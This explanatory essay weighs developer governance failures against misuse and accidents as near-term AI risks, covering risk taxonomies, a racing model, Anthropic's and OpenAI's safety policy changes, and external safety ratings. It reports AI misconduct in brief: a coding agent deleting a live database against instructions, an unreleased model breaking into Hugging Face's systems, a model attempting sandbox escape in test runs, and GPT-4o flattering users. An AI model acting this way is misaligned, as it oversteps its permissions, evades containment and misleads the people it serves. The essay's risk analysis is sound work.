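# Are developer governance failures, misuse or accidents the larger near-term AI risk?

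## What counts as a governance failure, misuse or an accident

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm when people use it to hurt others, when it fails or acts against its instructions, or when the company that built it takes too little care over what it releases. Researchers, officials and people inside the industry disagree about which is the most serious danger in the near term, roughly from now to 2030. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The governance view places the largest near-term risk in how these companies are run, the misuse view in hostile users, and the accident view in unreliable or disobedient systems.

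How a risk is classified affects where effort and money go and how the law responds. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) observes that people who worry about misuse borrow ideas from fields such as biotechnology. They propose reviewing research before publication, keeping dangerous tools away from bad actors and punishing offenders. People who worry about accidents turn to engineers and ask for systems that are easier to understand and less brittle. If the trouble starts with the pressures on the people who build the systems, better engineering will not fix it, and the remedies are regulation and legal liability.

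### The three categories

Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, scammers clone the voice of an executive or a family member and talk the victim into sending money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions executives who were tricked this way into authorising transfers of millions.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, from an AI system that fails or acts against its instructions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a case from July 2025, when a coding agent deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.)

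Two people who both rank accidents as the largest risk may have quite different events in mind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide accidents into mistakes and misalignment. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if, for example, it burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend, and on their definition it "knows", in a very loose sense, that its developer did not want the result. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misalignment or misuse, because standard safety engineering already works well against mistakes.

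A developer governance failure is harm, or risk of harm, that arises because a developer's decisions, incentives or internal checks were worse than it could reasonably have made them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a clear example, though it involves a self-driving car rather than a frontier model. An Uber car killed someone in early 2018, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

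Without the word "reasonably" in that definition, every accident would be a governance failure, since with hindsight some developer could always have tested for longer. Applying the word requires a judgment about what a careful developer would have done, and frontier AI has little settled practice to compare against. Safety frameworks and system cards come closest. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and they describe most such efforts as voluntary. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. An outsider can use the two documents to compare what a company promised with what it did, as far as the company chose to write either down.

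### Where developer governance falls in the existing taxonomies

There is no agreed way to classify AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, have now collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They found that frameworks use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Governance failure", for example, means inadequate regulation and oversight, rather than problems inside AI companies, in the 24-risk version of their scheme that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put to a panel of experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

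When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. They objected that both categories tend to capture only the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They added a third category, structure, for the incentives and circumstances that push even competent, well-meaning people towards risky choices. The disabled brake at Uber belongs in this category. But developer governance does not quite fit there. They call a risk structural when the danger would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. A company that forgets to run its own tests does not meet that condition, because it could simply run them. Plain carelessness therefore counts as an accident risk, for which the remedy is a more patient, competent or cautious engineer.

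*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four headings: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Developer governance falls under two of them. Competition that leads companies to put profit before safety comes under the AI race, while weak safety culture, leaked models, thin investment in safety research and suppressed internal warnings come under organizational risks. Organizational risks is also the heading for accidents in general, though a system that pursues goals against human interests goes under rogue AIs. An analyst using this scheme would attribute to the organization many events that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would classify as accidents.

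The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues with help from more than 100 experts, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks it discusses are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. None of the three categories covers how a developer is run. The chapter on managing risks does discuss the pressure to put speed before risk management and the incentive to keep important information proprietary, but it treats both as obstacles to managing risks. The report describes its categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so the lack of a category for developer governance does not mean that the report rules it out as a source of risk.

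Other schemes have the same gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, but its only categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so harm that the developer intends fits neither category. Their structural risks exclude any harm that one person could have prevented by acting differently. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact, from crime to catastrophe, and classifying a risk this way doesn't require knowing how a company made its decisions.

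Two taxonomies do include governance failures. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) built a decision tree from questions about an AI system's creators: whether one group is accountable for the technology, and whether that group expected a major impact, anticipated harm or intended harm. A company that foresees harm but carries on for profit or influence falls under "willful indifference". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, has a governance category that covers weak organizational structures, accountability, documentation and compliance, and calls it the primary failure mode in real incidents. It cites audit experience for this strong claim, and its example is discrimination by systems that nobody was required to check for fairness before launch, which is somewhat removed from frontier models.

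| Source | Main categories | Place of developer governance |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | misuse, accident, structure | partly structure, partly accident |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | AI race and organizational risks |
| Critch and Russell | six types, by what the creators expected and intended | mainly "willful indifference" |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | no clear place |
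| Bengio and colleagues | malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | none; an obstacle to risk management |
| *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* | governance, among others | a category of its own |

How these categories are defined affects the evidence. An expert survey or incident database with no category for developer governance cannot show that it is the largest risk, even if it is. A broad governance category creates the opposite bias, because some process could have caught almost any failure. One objection is that the categories overlap, and that governance failure may be more an earlier cause of misuse and accidents than an alternative to them.

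### Four kinds of developer governance failure

The term "developer governance failure" covers at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Carelessness can cause harm without competitive pressure or bad intent. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers, while tidying up code, accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The researchers wanted helpful, uplifting text, but the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. The sign error was an ordinary mistake; if there was a governance failure, it was leaving the run unwatched. Competition had little to do with a far worse accident outside AI, the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk. A procedural lapse and poor maintenance caused the release, which killed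 at least 66 people.

Carelessness can also build up slowly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organizations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, "not through negligence or malice" but through ordinary organizational dynamics. Its historical evidence is three technological disasters, which cannot show how many organizations drift in the same way without disaster. Such drift is also hard to fit into the definition of governance failure, because if nobody was negligent, it is not obvious that the developer could reasonably have done better. It should probably count if an outside reviewer could have spotted it.

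When companies cut corners to compete, by contrast, the people involved know what they are giving up, as Uber's engineers did when they knew that the brake was off. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, where growth, profit and schedule pressures overrode other concerns, and compares it to AI companies that reward staff for releases and give safety reviewers no veto. Better training would not help much, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore favour regulation that holds every developer to a common standard.

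The line between the two is blurry. The same paper presents the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a disaster without competitive pressure, since the space race had largely faded by then, but it also attributes the loss to a culture that put the pace of launches before safety. An organization can therefore be under schedule pressure even when it has no rival.

Concealment means that a developer keeps evidence of a danger from those who could act on it, or claims more safety than it has. Hendrycks and colleagues call the second practice "safetywashing"; one form of it is advertising an improvement in a model's general abilities as an improvement in safety. They also tell an invented story in which a company's chief risk officer resigns over a release and stays silent because of a non-disparagement agreement. The story illustrates why concealment deserves separate treatment. A regulator,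 a journalist or a board can catch a careless or hasty company only if they can see what it is doing. Ordinary commercial secrecy is milder, although the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

Deliberate abuse by insiders or leaders differs from other governance failures because somebody intends the harm. An employee might use an unreleased model to break into other firms' networks, or an executive might use one to gain political power. This is literally misuse too, and Critch and Russell put creators who intend harm in their own branch, "criminal weaponization". But there is a good reason to count it as a governance failure. The developer runs the usual defences against hostile users, which are access restrictions, monitoring and training the model to refuse harmful requests, and these do little against the people who can switch them off. Only checks on those people would help, and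 such checks are part of how the company governs itself.

### What "near-term" and "larger" mean

The near term runs from now to about 2030. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about almost the same period, late 2025 to late 2030. Their threshold for catastrophic harm, a useful reference point, is more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. Exotic accidents could still fall within this short window, because Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will have very powerful AI systems by 2030, meaning systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

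"Larger" is the more slippery word. A risk can be larger because it causes harm more often, because the harm is worse when it comes, or because its expected harm is higher, which means probability multiplied by damage. Two invented hazards show how the ranking moves:

- Hazard A: 1,000 incidents a year × $1 million each = $1 billion a year in expected harm.
- Hazard B: a 1-in-200 chance each year × $100 billion = $500 million a year in expected harm.

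A is more frequent and has the higher expected harm, while B is far more severe. If the yearly chance of B were instead 1 in 50, its expected harm would rise to $2 billion, more than A's. Five years without B would be about 98 per cent likely at the lower probability and about 90 per cent likely at the higher one, so a clean record does little to show which probability is right. Someone who counts incidents and someone who fears a catastrophe can therefore agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about which risk is larger.

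Expected harm is the usual measure for setting priorities, and Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk-management standard, ISO 31000, that recommends it. But it does not determine what to do, since two hazards with the same expected harm can call for quite different spending. The World Internet Conference recommends quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds that developers set in advance, and a working way to shut the system down.

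## The governance view: commercial pressure lowers safety

A frontier developer that releases a model first wins customers, revenue and investors, but much of the damage from a dangerous release falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such damage an externality. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will take more risk with other people's safety than those people would accept. On the governance view, this commercial pressure already shapes decisions about the most capable models.

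A made-up case shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $1 billion in lost business and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the developer would pay for a tenth of the damage.

- Expected harm that the delay prevents: 2% × $100 billion = $2 billion.
- Expected loss that the developer itself avoids: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million.

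The delay prevents twice as much harm as it costs, but it saves the developer only a fifth of what it costs, so the developer releases without waiting. This can happen even if nobody in the company is reckless. The delay would become profitable if the company had to pay for more than half of the damage.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that it has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a step towards selling shares to the public. Investors who pay that price presumably expect the company to remain among the leading developers. But the valuation also gives Anthropic a lot to lose. A small firm can risk a disaster it could never pay for, because bankruptcy caps its losses, whereas a company worth nearly a trillion dollars could pay for a very large one if a court held it responsible.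 However, Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that insiders think the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

### A model of the race

Rivalry gives developers a further reason to take fewer precautions, even if a disaster would harm them as much as everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) isolates this effect in a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

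A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability. The lead, *Δ*, is the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up.

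1. The leader picks a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up the whole gap by cutting precautions, which means a safety level just below *s − Δ*.
2. If the runner-up overtakes, its expected payoff is therefore just under *s − Δ*.
3. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking is tempting whenever *s − Δ* is larger than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* × *e* > *Δ*.

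The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up, so it chooses

*s* = *Δ* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The leader would prefer to be more careful, but if it raised its safety level to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it held back. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader take every precaution.

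The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster, before anyone knows how large the lead will be. With two teams, *µ* at 1 and enmity at 1, that chance is 50 per cent if the teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent, a much larger change than most of the others.

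Armstrong and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when developers know more about capabilities. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that openness will calm the race, since developers can see roughly where their rivals stand from public test scores. But a developer can disclose its safety tests or accidents without revealing much about how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that rivals need for an agreement.

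None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody has measured enmity or capability on the model's scales. The model has one race, one winner and no second release, whereas real developers release systems repeatedly and can lose customers or be sued over a bad one. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but in practice some safety work improves the product, because customers want a system that follows instructions. The runner-up must also be able to see how careful the leader is, which is hard from outside a company. In the other direction, the model leaves out the externality, because a disaster hurts each team as much as it can hurt anyone. Adding bystanders whose losses the teams ignore would lower safety further.

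### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer rewriting its safety framework with rivals in mind. It built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic would have matching safeguards ready. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

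The pledge was never quite unconditional, though many people had taken it to be. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

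The main reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

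Anthropic's announcement gives other reasons. The company's tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk is high. The political climate had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company may be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. RAND, a US research institute, considers meeting its highest standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft "currently not possible".

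According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also justified the change by arguing that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This supports the governance view rather well, since Anthropic is conceding that cost can distort a safety judgment even at a company that takes the judgment seriously.

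One of Anthropic's thresholds was already close when the company replaced it. In its online version history (Anthropic, 2026), an entry for 10 February says the company believed its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, set at the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and turned the obligation into a recommendation for the whole industry. The timing looks bad, although it does not establish a motive. On 10 February Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised at an earlier launch, and that report addresses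 some of the same risks.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
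| It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| The race is close and at least one competitor cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |

The first row is close to what the racing model predicts, since the leader can maintain safety only while it is ahead. In the last row, where the model predicts the most danger, the company keeps its discretion. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. This has some value, but outsiders cannot hold the company to a pause that it has promised only to consider.

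Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, and they think it is better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one that nobody would follow. They also welcome the addition of a public roadmap of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. They still worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk, while the company releases the model anyway, will not be the credible alarm that a pause would have been. They also think that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for binding rules than it has.

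Another weakness of the collective action argument is that every developer can use it. Each can believe that it is the careful one and that the others would do worse in its place, and if all of them act on that belief, nobody stops. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is using the argument sincerely or for convenience. Still, the episode is weaker evidence of harm than some of the reaction implied, because Anthropic kept the safeguards already in force. The promises it withdrew were about future models, and included a plan to protect them against theft by hostile states.

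### Competitor clauses and shorter tests

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, also has a competitor clause. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area of capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released or built a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

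These conditions are stricter than simply allowing a company to match its competitors, and the requirement to announce the change would at least let critics respond. The weak point is the judgment about overall risk. Each additional dangerous model adds less danger than the one before, so every company that follows the first can describe its own contribution as small. The minimum standard also depends on the most careless rival, so a company could meet it and still be unsafe.

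The clause may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework and applying tougher safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The most direct evidence of what commercial pressure has already done to safety work is a Financial Times report from April 2025. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's staff and outside testing groups had only days to assess new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later and more capable model (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called it "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*),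 and some researchers inside the company thought it no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI answered that it still gave priority to safety, through automated tools and tests on nearly final versions of its models.

All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report, which cites anonymous sources. Less time does not necessarily make testing worse, since automation speeds up the work and testers can reuse methods they developed for earlier models. But the sources also complained of fewer resources and less thorough tests, which automation does not explain.

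By its own account, OpenAI has since moved in the other direction. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that they slow the company's releases. OpenAI has also paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer in a close race can therefore slow down. OpenAI tightened its rules after July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This fits a pattern in which developers strengthen safety measures after a public failure and relax them in quieter periods, but two episodes at one company are too few to establish it.

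### Why safety might pay

Some commercial incentives favour caution over haste. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the incentives that lead companies in other industries to make safe products whether or not they care about safety. Customers avoid products that hurt them, courts award damages, and regulators impose penalties. Companies with a reputation for safety can also charge more for their products.

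They accept that these forces may be too weak for AI and that competition can then push developers to invest too little in safety, but they think companies can sometimes solve this problem by cooperating. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other and share both the gains from care and the losses from carelessness. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival breaks the agreement and gains little by breaking it first. In its reasons for dropping its pledge, Anthropic effectively argued that a frontier AI company would lose too much if rivals didn't cooperate, since a company that paused alone would expect to fall behind.

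There is some evidence that safety practices spread between companies. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic also found that it could introduce its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The safeguards mostly protect the public rather than paying customers, so a company that cared only about its customers would have had little reason to build them. Reputation, the prospect of regulation or the convictions of the staff must have influenced the decision. But when it announced this finding, Anthropic warned that the cost may not stay reasonable at higher levels of capability, which is where proponents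 of the governance view expect problems.

Commercial incentives probably do far more to prevent everyday unreliability than rare catastrophes, because the victims differ. A customer whose database an AI agent deletes can change supplier the next day, so developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent that kind of accident. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and may never learn which model it was. Liability could give developers some financial reason to prevent such attacks, but only if the victims can prove the connection and the company can pay.

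### Airlines and nuclear plants

Older industries offer a rough check on whether financial pressure lowers safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. The governance view would predict this if companies short of money cut spending on maintenance or training. However, the correlation could have other explanations, such as poor management causing both financial losses and accidents.

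Evidence from nuclear power counts against the view that commercial pressure lowers safety. After several US states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The new owners earned more when a reactor produced more, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. She found no sign that safety got worse at the sold reactors, and some measures improved, even though these reactors generated more electricity.

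The two findings are compatible. The airline study covers companies that were short of profit, and the nuclear study covers companies with a stronger incentive to seek it. A reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, so much of the maintenance that protects the public also protects the owner's income. Together, the studies count against the broad claim that the profit motive lowers safety, and support the narrower claim that safety suffers when a company is short of money or when an unsafe product still makes money.

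It is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier AI. Neither industry was racing towards a single prize, so neither study tests the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Both studies rely largely on events common enough to count, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Both industries also had government safety inspectors throughout. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order an unsafe reactor to close, so carelessness can cost an operator money well before anyone is hurt. The nuclear result would be a better guide to AI if an outside body could likewise cut off a developer's income from a dangerous model before it caused harm.

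## The governance view: internal checks are weak

A developer under commercial pressure can still avoid a dangerous release if someone inside the company can stop it. Frontier developers employ people to do this, but on the governance view, those people have too little power over the executives who want to launch.

### How a release decision should work

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a concrete example of the process:

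1. Staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior safety staff, reviews the results and the planned safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead.
3. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive names, decides.
4. A committee of the board of directors can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

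Many companies outside AI would add an internal audit team. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management works. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. In the model that most listed companies follow, the managers who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks, specialists such as a safety team help and challenge them, and the auditors check the work of both.

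Two sociologists have explained how a process like this can fail even when everyone in it is competent. Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), studied the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas damaged the seals on several flights. The design did not allow for any such damage, but engineers and managers took each safe return as evidence that it was tolerable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts departures from its own standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), concluded that some technologies, such as nuclear reactors, will sometimes have serious accidents however careful the staff are, because small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can step in.

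Normalized deviance is easiest to imagine in testing. Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. That rate may be acceptable with good safeguards. But if Anthropic sells the model for six months without trouble, a 2 per cent rate in its successor will look almost normal, even though nobody decided it was safe. A limit set in advance would force somebody to make that decision openly.

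A safety team usually only advises. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, recommends removing that power. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. According to the index, it is also unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives. Advisers also lose influence when their warnings seem not to come true. If a team objects to five launches and all five go well, executives will probably take the sixth objection less seriously, even though five successful launches are little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

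Executives decide based on summaries of many separate reviews. Perrow's theory suggests they might miss problems that arise between the parts reviewed, because the reviewers for biology, hacking and everyday behaviour can each approve their own part while nobody examines how the parts interact.

A board can reverse only the decisions it knows about. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute did not concern a particular release, and the staff may have had good reasons to support him. Still, the directors could not use their main legal power without risking the company's collapse.

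Internal auditors could tell a board what its managers had left out, and Schuett suggests that whistleblowers could report to the auditors. He concedes that auditing slows work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors have to be able to recognise bad practices. That may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the field has so few settled practices.

A check at release can also come too late, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. A few days before the breach, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely.

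### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, despite its own testers' doubts. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an unusually frank account the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

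OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked useful alone, but the company came to believe that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. This is the kind of fault Perrow described, and no review of a single change would have found it.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version liked it. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although its researchers had been discussing the problem for some time. The company launched the model on the basis of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

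The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because people tend to like being agreed with, and their approval made the fault look like an improvement. The testers' doubts look more serious in hindsight than they did at the time, when "slightly off" was a weak reason to delay a launch. OpenAI also corrected the error quickly and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the user metrics look good. The case is therefore modest evidence about catastrophic risk, but good evidence about how a developer weighed expert unease against positive user metrics.

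### What the ratings found

Outsiders rarely get such an account, so most systematic assessments start from what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score.

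Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Most developers could therefore promise much stronger internal checks by adopting commitments that others have already made. Only Anthropic described in any detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, the kind of limit that could prevent a slow drift in test results.

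These percentages sound worse than they are. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because the older industries had decades to develop their methods. They also rated a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, from July 2026, covers a wider range of evidence. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute collected public documents, research and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the US school scale, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the area grades.

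Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | Framework score (December 2025) | Governance part of that score | Index grade (July 2026) | Governance part of that grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
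| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The two governance columns measure different things. Three of the institute's four governance indicators cover whistleblowing and the fourth covers legal structure, while Stelling and colleagues looked for decision rules, risk officers and audits. Google DeepMind does much better in the index than in the framework scores, where Meta narrowly beats it. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments in its framework, while other assessments also count things like published safety research.

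### Why a good rating may not mean good practice

A company can follow careful procedures without publishing them, or break promises it has published. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share its test results but released its model Grok 4 without a system card. They check only whether a commitment exists, so a developer that sets a danger threshold far too high still gets credit for having one.

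The Future of Life Institute similarly cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also concedes that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on documents. Safety culture is what several former employees complain about most.

Nobody has shown that highly rated companies have fewer serious failures. Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume that better frameworks are linked to lower risk. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. One breach does not discredit the index, especially since the companies with the best grades also build the most capable models, so more can go wrong. But it is a reason not to treat a high grade as evidence that a company's risk is low.

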